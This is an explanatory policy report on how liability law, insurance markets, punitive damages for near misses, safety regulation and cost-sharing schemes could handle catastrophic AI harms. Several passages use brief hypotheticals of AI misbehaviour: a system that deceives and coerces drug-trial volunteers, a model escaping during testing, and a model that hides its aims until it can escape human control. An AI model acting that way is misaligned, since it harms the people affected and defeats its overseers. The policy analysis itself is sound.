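| Liability | Victims need not prove fault, so the insurer gains little from legal manoeuvres | American victims usually have to prove fault |
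| Insurer | It specialises in the risk and is independent of the developer | Specialists are new and small, and developers may insure themselves |
| Competition | Insurers compete by judging risk well | They might compete by asking fewer questions |

Workers' compensation supports Trout's view of liability. American laws of the 1910s made employers pay for workplace injuries even without proof of fault, and insurers responded by sending inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery probably explains part of that fall.

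The evidence from nuclear power is more mixed. American plant owners must join an industry safety body before they can buy cover from their mutual insurer, which uses the body's inspections to set premiums. Trout credits this system with much of the industry's improvement since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the plant's owner already had liability insurance from a different insurer when the accident happened, and Trout accepts that it is hard to tell how many accidents that insurer had prevented. Federal regulators can also close a dangerous plant, so it is hard to separate their influence from the insurers'.

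Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI much safer, but that an ordinary market will not achieve this, so he wants the law to require insurance against catastrophes. His argument applies only to accidents, because nobody can insure their own deliberate attacks.

### The record of cyber insurance

The American government once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the market. Officials expected insurers to collect data on attacks, learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, far faster than Congress could pass laws.

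In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to improve security. Insurers lacked data, partly because the law required companies to report thefts of personal information but few other attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced an unexpected wave of claims from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers then doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers.

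They also struggled to find out how secure a customer was. Most used long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or say that staff needed a second form of identification to log in and forget to mention a few old accounts that did not require one. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same as before.

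*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that customers and brokers pressed for quick assessments, so many insurers kept using questionnaires rather than look more closely and risk losing customers to competitors. Even after an attack, insurers did not always learn which defences had failed, because the lawyers they provided sometimes discouraged investigators from writing down details that victims could use in court.

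Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, some of them worse. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work best. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough for insurers to study. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

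These articles rely on evidence of how insurers set prices and assessed customers. They do not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so the evidence does not rule out that insurance improved security somewhat. But it does show that insurers often failed to get good information even when they had a financial interest in it, which is a serious problem for Weil's proposal.

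### Replies to the sceptics

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) responds to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have recently improved. He says that many now scan their customers' systems throughout the year, with help from the cloud companies that run those systems, and that insurers have agreed on some defences every customer must have. CSIS is more critical, saying that cyber insurers never acquired tools for seeing inside a customer's security. On either account, the market took about 20 years to reach this point, which is a long time to wait for insurers of frontier AI to do the same.

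AI may be easier to examine than a nuclear plant in one respect. Although an insurer cannot test a plant by trying to cause a meltdown, it can hire people to attack an AI model and see whether the safeguards hold. Such tests are fairly cheap, and the insurer can repeat them whenever the model changes.

Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. If the premium rises with a developer's size, a developer that expands will pay more even if the insurer knows nothing about its safeguards. This discourages the industry from growing recklessly, although it does not reward any company for being careful. The approach works only if size is a reasonable guide to danger. Trout's own example of an accident that harms strangers is a model that escapes during testing. That model has earned nothing, so a premium based on revenue would not reflect the risk it poses.

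Weil argues that the law should guard against careless insurers by making cover compulsory, leaving the developer to bear part of each loss, and requiring the insurer to hold enough capital to pay. A developer could still look for the least demanding insurer. Weil expects insurers that are too lenient to lose money on claims, and for common losses they probably would. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim for it. During those years, the insurer could win customers from stricter rivals.

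Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has a financial interest in this debate. He finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it. Weil, Schwarcz and Wolff are university professors.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, so lawyers and insurers generally assume the policies cover it. Many insurers are now preparing to exclude it. Standard wording for excluding generative AI became available in January 2026, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have asked state regulators to approve exclusions. By April the regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Not all insurers with approval will use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so.

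Some exclusions are very broad. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. In July 2026, the business that writes the standard wording confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 were covered, nine had limited cover and 90 were excluded. This count overstates the gap, since nobody needs every policy to cover every risk. Injury and physical damage caused by faulty AI, the harms that matter most to third parties, were still insurable.

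A few companies sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and pays if a system does worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers errors and breaches of regulations. AIUC insures AI agents that meet its own safety standard, and outside testers check the agents against it every three months. This is close to what Weil has in mind, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier developer would need.

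Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged it, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says the company was reportedly using some of its own money, though how much was unclear. Trout reports that insurers have balked at covering the multibillion-dollar lawsuits both companies face.

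The table compares these sums with the $500 billion disaster.

| | Cover | Share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's highest limit | $25 million | 0.005% |
| AIUC's highest limit | $50 million | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.06% |
| Trout's upper limit for commercial insurance | $20 billion | 4% |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Unless a captive buys cover from outside insurers, the developer still relies on its own money and has no independent inspector.

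Insurers limit their cover partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance of making a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten, costing about $100 million in total. But if all the businesses rely on the same model and it fails, the insurer could owe $10 billion.

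The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the shortage will last. They argued in May 2026 that the worries about AI insurance would turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies were already paying some AI claims, they noted, and they expected a separate market to develop as it had for cyber risks. Their prediction seems plausible for everyday losses such as chatbot errors. It is much less likely to hold for disasters that harm strangers, because a developer that could not pay for such a disaster has little reason to insure against it.

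### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers can price coverage for a disaster that has never happened. Weil notes that they covered satellites before there was any record of failed launches, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They need a price at which they are willing to risk their money, and they can set it high if they are unsure.

Suppose an insurer offers $50 million of cover and thinks the chance of a full claim is about 1% a year, but could be as high as 4%. The expected annual claim is $500,000 at 1% and $2 million at 4%, so a cautious insurer might charge $2 million plus expenses. If the developer then lets independent experts examine its safeguards, and they convince the insurer that the chance is at most 1.5%, the price could fall to $750,000 plus expenses. The review would save the developer $1.25 million a year and give the insurer a better estimate.

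Trout offers nuclear power as evidence that such estimates can be good. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of operating a reactor, whereas a government report estimated one per 20,000. For $1 billion of cover, the yearly price per reactor would be $2.5 million by the insurers' estimate and $50,000 by the government's. Trout says the insurers were right to within a factor of about ten and the government was not. There have been few serious nuclear accidents to check either figure against, but the example suggests that having money at stake can improve a forecast.

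Insurers can price AI this way only if they can examine the models. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the insurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers often cannot. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because it considered this ability dangerous. The best models also score so highly on many public tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Compulsory insurance might help, because a developer could not operate without cover, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that would not let it run its own tests.

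The size of a loss is hard to predict too. CSIS lists AI losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Averaging such different losses does little to predict the size of the next one.

### Rehearsing an AI disaster

Insurers can also estimate losses from hypothetical disasters, and the American government already requires this for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the cost of very large terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes a fictional attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they would owe. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

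In the 2026 exercise, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud company with malicious software. The Treasury specifies the exact location of the crash, the types of building affected and how long the cloud service takes to restore, which is up to a week. Each insurer adds up the claims it would face for property damage, lost business and injuries, and works out how much of the total it would pay and how much the government would pay.

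The exercise is compulsory for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of them respond. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar private exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants released a large amount of radiation and caused losses of over $240 billion.

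These exercises can reveal gaps in cover before a real disaster does. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the attack on the Virginia data centres would cause $14.6 billion in insured losses. About 88% of that would fall under a type of cover that the terrorism programme was not designed to handle. Congress now has to decide whether to renew the programme. The Senate voted unanimously to renew it on September 28, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

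*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) says AI needs this kind of exercise because people tend to judge future dangers by what they have already experienced, so they may never consider the worst AI disasters, let alone estimate their probability. The paper proposes inventing disaster scenarios systematically and then having insurance experts work out the consequences. Carpenter and colleagues add that the scenarios would be useful even if the cost estimates were rough, because planners who imagine a particular disaster may think of ways to prevent it.

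An AI disaster could spread much further than a terrorist attack, and one failure could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues accept this objection but reply that insurers already know something about many of the consequences. For example, a failed cloud service costs businesses much the same whether terrorists or an AI model caused it. Trout also supports such exercises, because he thinks insurers price disasters well once they know they are covering them.

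The Treasury's exercise would need changes before it could help set premiums for AI developers. It estimates how much an attack would cost but not how likely one is, and a premium depends on both. It also counts only insured losses. If insurers excluded AI from more of their policies each year, the estimate for the same disaster would keep falling even though the harm stayed the same. An exercise for AI should therefore estimate total damage as well.

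With only a single estimate for each disaster, careful developers would also get no credit for their safeguards, so the government could ask insurers to price every scenario twice, with and without a particular safeguard. In the earlier example, an emergency shutdown system cut an escaped model's damage from $500 billion to $100 billion. If insurers estimated a similar reduction, regulators would have a reason to require the system, even though no insurer could offer a discount that reflected the full $400 billion.

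## Harm larger than any firm or insurer can pay

The $500 billion disaster would exhaust any insurance policy a developer could buy, and Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much as the COVID-19 pandemic or more. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he put the largest insurance policies at about $10 billion. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they assess new regulations, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths at that value.

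| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Trout's upper limit for commercial insurance | $20 billion |
| Damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 | $125 billion |
| The disaster in the earlier examples | $500 billion |
| Capital of the world's reinsurers in 2024 | $700 billion |
| A million deaths at $10 million each | $10 trillion |
| Cost of COVID-19 to the United States | $16 trillion |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The Katrina figure is mostly property damage, while the COVID-19 estimate also includes deaths, illness and lost output. The estimate of capital held by reinsurers, which insure other insurers, comes from the broker Aon. Like ordinary insurers' capital, it already backs coverage for storms, earthquakes and many other risks, so only a small part of it could support policies for AI developers.

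A developer might not even be legally liable for the full cost of a disaster. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that negligence law does not protect people against every kind of loss, and argues that courts should extend it to some of the economic harm that AI models could cause.

### Market value and collectable assets

Victims of a disaster could collect only a fraction of their losses even if the responsible company's market value exceeds the cost of the disaster. Suppose investors value a developer at $1.5 trillion, three times the cost of the $500 billion disaster, and its revenue is $60 billion a year. At that rate, it would take 25 years to bring in $1.5 trillion, even before subtracting its costs. Most of its value therefore comes from profits it has not yet made, and a disaster could prevent it from making them.

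After a disaster, a developer could pay its victims by selling new shares, but only if its business was still worth more than it owed. Suppose it owed $500 billion and investors thought the business would be worth $750 billion, half its earlier value, once it had paid. New investors could put in $500 billion in return for two-thirds of the company. But if the government withdrew the company's models and the business was worth only $175 billion, nobody would put in $500 billion.

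Other creditors would also claim a share of what was left. If the developer had agreed to buy years of computing power, its suppliers would want compensation for the broken contracts, although they could reduce their losses by selling that computing power elsewhere. In an American bankruptcy, unsecured creditors usually share the remaining money in proportion to their claims. Suppose $100 billion remained, victims claimed $500 billion and suppliers claimed $300 billion. The victims would get $62.5 billion, or 12.5 cents for each dollar they claimed.

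### Where wealth stops making a difference

A firm's payment rises with the harm until the firm has nothing left to pay, then stays the same however large the harm is. The table shows how much victims could collect from three firms with different amounts of collectable assets, and what share of the harm that would cover.

| Harm | Firm with $2 billion | Firm with $50 billion | Firm with $200 billion |
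|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion (100%) | $1 billion (100%) | $1 billion (100%) |
| $100 billion | $2 billion (2%) | $50 billion (50%) | $100 billion (100%) |
| $500 billion | $2 billion (0.4%) | $50 billion (10%) | $200 billion (40%) |
| $16 trillion | $2 billion (0.01%) | $50 billion (0.3%) | $200 billion (1.25%) |

Victims of a $1 billion accident would recover their full losses from any of these firms. If the harm were $100 billion or $500 billion, the amount they recovered would depend heavily on the firm's wealth. If it were $16 trillion, they would recover almost nothing from even the richest firm, and if nobody survived, no firm would pay anything. The argument that rich firms may take more risk because they can compensate their victims therefore applies only to harms in the middle of this range.

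The richest firm still has the most to lose, so it has the most reason to prevent a disaster. But once the harm exceeds its assets, it has no financial reason to limit any further harm. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. Under strict liability the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

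Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. If the safer release gave the developer even a one in five chance of persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care, the developer would save almost $2 billion on average. This works only if courts will treat a release itself as careless, which Weil doubts. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

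Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows that negligence liability may not be enough. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. The $200 million programme is best for society. Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two more expensive programmes, but the incentive is too weak for the $200 million one. If the developer did nothing, its expected payment would be only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million on safety even to avoid all liability. It might spend $50 million if a court would accept that as reasonable care.

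### Damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe after a near miss, while they still have the money. In his example, a company asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The company could not have been sure that a system that would do this would never do anything worse, so Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

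The size of the award follows from the amount the developer should expect to pay. Let N be the expected harm that victims could never collect, and let q be the chance of an accident small enough for victims to collect damages. If the court awards punitive damages of D after such an accident, the developer expects to pay q × D. This should equal N, so

D = N / q.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a disaster that would leave $500 billion of harm unpaid. The expected uncollectable harm, N, is $100 million. If the chance of a smaller accident is 10%, the award for that accident should be $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion. A precaution that halved the chance of the disaster would reduce the award to $500 million and save the developer $50 million on average, so the developer would be willing to spend up to $50 million on it.

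Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a fuller formula for the amount each plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

Here C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total collectable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction compares how closely this accident is related to the disaster with how closely the average accident is. If precautions that halve the expected harm from an accident also halve the risk of disaster, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the risk of disaster by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2, and the award is a fifth as large. Developers therefore gain little from preventing minor errors that are unrelated to a catastrophe.

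The formula gives the same award as the simpler calculation if C<sub>T</sub> accounts for the chance that no accident happens. With a 10% chance of a single accident that does $50 million of harm, C<sub>T</sub> is $5 million and the award is again $1 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system actually did. C<sub>T</sub> would then be $50 million, so the award would fall to $100 million and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million, a tenth of the right amount.

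### Can courts set the right award?

The award depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. If one expert puts the chance of the disaster at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 50,000, the award could be $10 billion by the first estimate or $100 million by the second. Weil suggests that specialists test whether the model can cause particular catastrophes and how likely it is to do so. They would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known before the accident.

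He also argues that juries don't need to be accurate in every case, as long as their awards are right on average. But this works only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, but three juries in four award nothing and the fourth awards $4 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $2 billion would pay only $500 million on average.

Existing law would also block many of these awards. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to change this. They did not adopt an earlier proposal by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that punitive damages should make up for cases where injurers escape liability. Ramakrishnan thinks some developers could face punitive damages even under the present rule, because a jury might well find a developer reckless if it defended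 a dangerous release by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk.

The Constitution further limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the victims' compensation would be acceptable. In the example, an accident that did $50 million in harm led to a $1 billion award, 20 times the compensation. An award of nine times would be $450 million, which would lower the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $45 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. This is a serious obstacle for Weil, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are outside the case.

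In the Californian case *Doe v. David*, a jury awarded $100 million in compensation and eight times as much in punitive damages. The law firm Proskauer considers this ratio very high but not necessarily unconstitutional, although it might be excessive given such large compensation. The jurors had asked the court whether a multiple of ten came from a statute or was "just a suggestion". Jurors who are unsure about a multiple in an ordinary case would probably need a lot of help judging the probability of an AI catastrophe. Weil thinks a state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, and that a clear statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court by warning companies in advance.

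### When the developer cannot pay the award

A near-miss award can exceed a developer's assets, just as ordinary damages can. If the chance of a smaller accident in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the right award would be $10 billion. The developer with $200 billion could pay that in full, but the developer with $2 billion would expect to pay only $20 million, a fifth of the expected uncollectable harm.

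Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses, or "warning shots", for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a developer can pay through insurance. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that amount. For punitive damages to cover a $16 trillion disaster, there would have to be 80 expected near misses for each catastrophe if the developer has $200 billion, and 8,000 if it has $2 billion. Near-miss damages therefore extend the range of harms a developer has to take into account, but much further for a rich developer than for a poor one.

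No realistic damages award would be large enough to cover the risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. If a developer could be made to pay for that risk only after a near miss, and the chance of a near miss was 10%, the award would have to be $800 billion.

Juries may also have to leave the defendant solvent. In 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, plus $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, after a crash involving its Autopilot system (Fortune, 2025). According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources but not to award an amount that would financially destroy the company. The punitive award was about 0.02% of Tesla's value of about $1 trillion. But for a developer worth $2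 billion, the same instruction would rule out many of the awards that Weil's formula requires.

A developer that expects to lose such a case may also become more reckless before the trial ends. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing damages it can't pay has a reason to gamble on further risky projects. A hurried release might earn enough to save the company, and if it causes another disaster instead, the shareholders lose nothing more, because the first case was going to wipe out their investment anyway.

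### When there is no warning

Weil worries that developers might prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, but the risk of the $500 billion disaster stays the same. A court that knew this would double the award to $2 billion, so the developer would gain nothing. But if the developer eliminated near misses completely, no court could ever make the award.

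Developers might also avoid finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that tests carefully creates evidence for the people who later sue it, because the results can show both that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger. If a developer had a report putting the chance of disaster at 1 in 5,000, plaintiffs could argue for a $1 billion award much more easily. Such evidence can be hard to get. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to find important crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having.

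Legislatures could increase damages for companies that fail to investigate and report accidents. Ramakrishnan also considers making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to look for the danger. This would help with the problem of limited assets, because directors could lose their own money even if the company had none. But he doubts that any of these changes would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

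Some disasters may happen without a smaller one first. A model that wanted to escape human control might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, as Weil acknowledges. A model that could help someone design a virus might cause no serious harm until a terrorist succeeded in using it. Weil told AXRP that other policies would be necessary for risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. He also pointed out that the threat of damages can work even if no near miss happens, as long as developers think one is likely. This reply doesn't help if developers have good reason to think near misses are unlikely.

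### The case for safety rules in advance

If the threat of damages can't make a developer careful enough, the government can set safety rules that the developer must follow before anyone is hurt. According to Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), whether liability or regulation works better depends on how much the government and private parties know about the risk, whether injurers can pay for all the harm, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

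The largest AI harms could exceed what developers can pay, which is a strong argument for regulating those risks. The difficulty of suing also favours regulation, because victims may be unable to trace a cyberattack or an epidemic to a particular model. Liability is often cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, whereas regulators must supervise everyone. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because there are few developers to supervise. The main argument for liability is that developers know more than the government about their own models.

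Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares liability with regulation when each firm knows how much harm it could do but may be unable to pay for it. The regulator knows how the possible harm varies across firms, but not how much any particular firm could do, so it has to set the same standard of care for everyone. This standard makes the less dangerous firms spend too much on care and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability allows each firm to use what it knows, but a firm ignores any harm beyond its assets.

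Suppose half of developers have models that could do $100 billion of harm and the other half have models that could do $900 billion. As in the earlier illustration, spending $500 million on care reduces the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000, and doubling the spending halves the chance. Developers should spend $224 million on each of the less dangerous models and $671 million on each of the more dangerous ones. A regulator that can't tell which models are more dangerous does best by requiring every developer to spend $500 million per model. The table compares this rule with strict liability, assuming that all developers have the same assets. The cost to society is the average cost of care plus expected harm.

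| Developers' assets | Spending under liability: less dangerous model | Spending under liability: more dangerous model | Cost to society under liability | Cost to society under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $32 million | $32 million | $7.9 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $224 million | $316 million | $1.09 billion | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $224 million | $500 million | $0.92 billion | $1 billion |

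In this example, the crude rule is better than liability unless victims could collect more than about $300 billion from developers. If both kinds of model could do ten times as much harm, that threshold would rise to about $3 trillion, roughly three times what Tesla was worth in 2025.

The required spending is the same for rich and poor developers, because the regulator bases it on the average harm and the cost of preventing it. A developer's wealth affects only how much more care liability leads it to take. Shavell found that using regulation and liability together is often best. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, which wastes less of the safer firms' money. But if firms' assets are small enough compared with the harm, liability doesn't lead any firm to do more than the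 standard requires.

### What regulators do not know

Weil thinks this kind of argument expects too much of regulators. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that safety rules require officials to identify the right precautions before the industry has settled on good practices. Liability leaves that decision to the companies, and courts can judge the case later, when they know more about what happened. Weil accepts that it is hard to estimate the size of a risk for a punitive award, but a regulator that writes detailed rules has to know both how large the risk is and what would reduce it.

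This is a good reason to rely on liability for harms that developers can pay for. It is a much weaker reason for the largest harms, because a developer has no financial reason to use its knowledge to prevent damage it would never pay for. In Shavell's model, regulation works better than liability when firms' assets are low enough, even though the regulator cannot tell which firms are more dangerous.

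The government may also know things that developers do not. Shavell extends his model to a case where only the regulator knows something that affects the harm every firm could do. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group is trying to make a virus. If developers underestimate the danger, even those that could pay for the harm will take too little care, and a safety standard can correct this.

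Regulators also don't have to specify every precaution. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models. He also wants it to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. This would produce some of the knowledge that regulators lack and give developers less opportunity to stay ignorant. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he considered strong rules in advance "urgently required".

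Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects the view, which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors put forward, that liability should mainly fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Weil would allow some safety rules, but he wants legislation to state clearly that following them does not protect a developer from being sued. He also accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, the government may have to approve AI models before their release, much as it approves new drugs.

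## Sharing the excess among firms, investors and the state

Safety rules can make a disaster less likely, but they don't compensate the victims if one happens anyway. If the harm exceeds what the responsible company and its insurers can pay, other companies, investors or taxpayers have to cover the rest, or the victims bear the loss. The United States decided long ago how to divide the cost of nuclear accidents and failed rocket launches, and most proposals for AI borrow from those arrangements.

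### Nuclear power

Under the Price-Anderson Act, every company that owns a large American reactor helps pay for a serious accident at any such reactor. The table gives the amounts for 2025, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
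| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

The owner buys the site's insurance in advance, for an average of about $1.1 million a year if the site has one reactor. Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident somewhere does more than $500 million of damage to the public. Each owner then owes the same amount per reactor, however safe its plant is. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts total coverage at about $16.3 billion for one accident.

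The law limits owners' payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate the industry would take almost seven years to pay its full share, so victims might have to wait for the money. The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

An accident could easily exceed the limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 released radiation from three Japanese reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount. But no American accident has exhausted the first layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, and they paid quickly, advancing living expenses to families who had left their homes.

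The scheme raises the amount victims can collect but reduces the amount the operator pays. Suppose an operator with one reactor and $5 billion in assets has an accident that does $100 billion of damage. Under ordinary liability, victims could take the operator's $5 billion and whatever insurance it had bought. Under the Act they could collect $16.3 billion, but only about $166 million would come from the operator's own money. The operator would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, which for many companies is probably a stronger reason to be careful than liability.

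Sharing the bill gives operators a reason to watch one another, since another operator's accident could cost a company with ten reactors about $1.7 billion. They do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the institute once got a company's top executives fired by alerting the company's board and the federal regulator to warnings the executives had ignored.

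However, the shared payments may not explain this vigilance. Congress introduced them in 1975, at only $5 million per reactor, and the industry founded the institute four years later, after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout himself gives much of the credit to peer pressure and the constant threat of stricter regulation. Operators also knew that another accident could turn the public against all of them.

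### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap subsidises nuclear power, because operators need not insure against the worst accidents. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* argues that new plants would probably be uneconomic if their owners had to buy full cover. The economist Anthony Heyes made the case in more detail in a magazine article for the Cato Institute (2002). He thought a worst-case accident could cause $100 billion of damage, and quoted Vice President Dick Cheney as saying that nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed the Act.

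Heyes has the better of the argument over whether the liability limit is a subsidy, because protection against a rare loss has value even in years when the loss does not happen. Benjamin Zycher, a defender of the Act, replied to the criticism that there had been no actual subsidy, since no accident had ever exceeded the limit. Heyes answered that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The Hill's *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (2016) still called the subsidy criticism "simply incorrect". An industry representative told the Senate that customers pay for the cover through their electricity bills. That is true of the cover that operators buy, but nobody pays in advance for the harm above it.

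A better defence of the cap is that victims get something in return. Owners accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Supporters argue that victims can therefore count on compensation that they might receive later, or not at all, under ordinary law.

The size of the subsidy is very uncertain. One study used the premiums that operators pay for limited cover to estimate what they would pay for full cover, and put the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and a co-author then corrected an error and reduced the estimate about tenfold. He later warned readers not to trust either figure. The method assumes that insurers know the true risk of a huge accident and charge accordingly, but Heyes thought they knew as little about it as economists did. Anyone estimating the value of a similar cap for AI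 developers would have even less evidence.

### Rocket launches

The cover required for a rocket launch depends on the launch, not on the company's wealth. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, estimates the "maximum probable loss". Federal rules (eCFR) define this as the largest loss that could reasonably be expected, excluding third-party losses with a probability below one in ten million. The company must then show that it could pay this amount, usually by buying insurance. A company worth $2 billion and one worth $200 billion would need the same cover for identical launches over the same towns, although the richer company could more easily provide it from its own assets.

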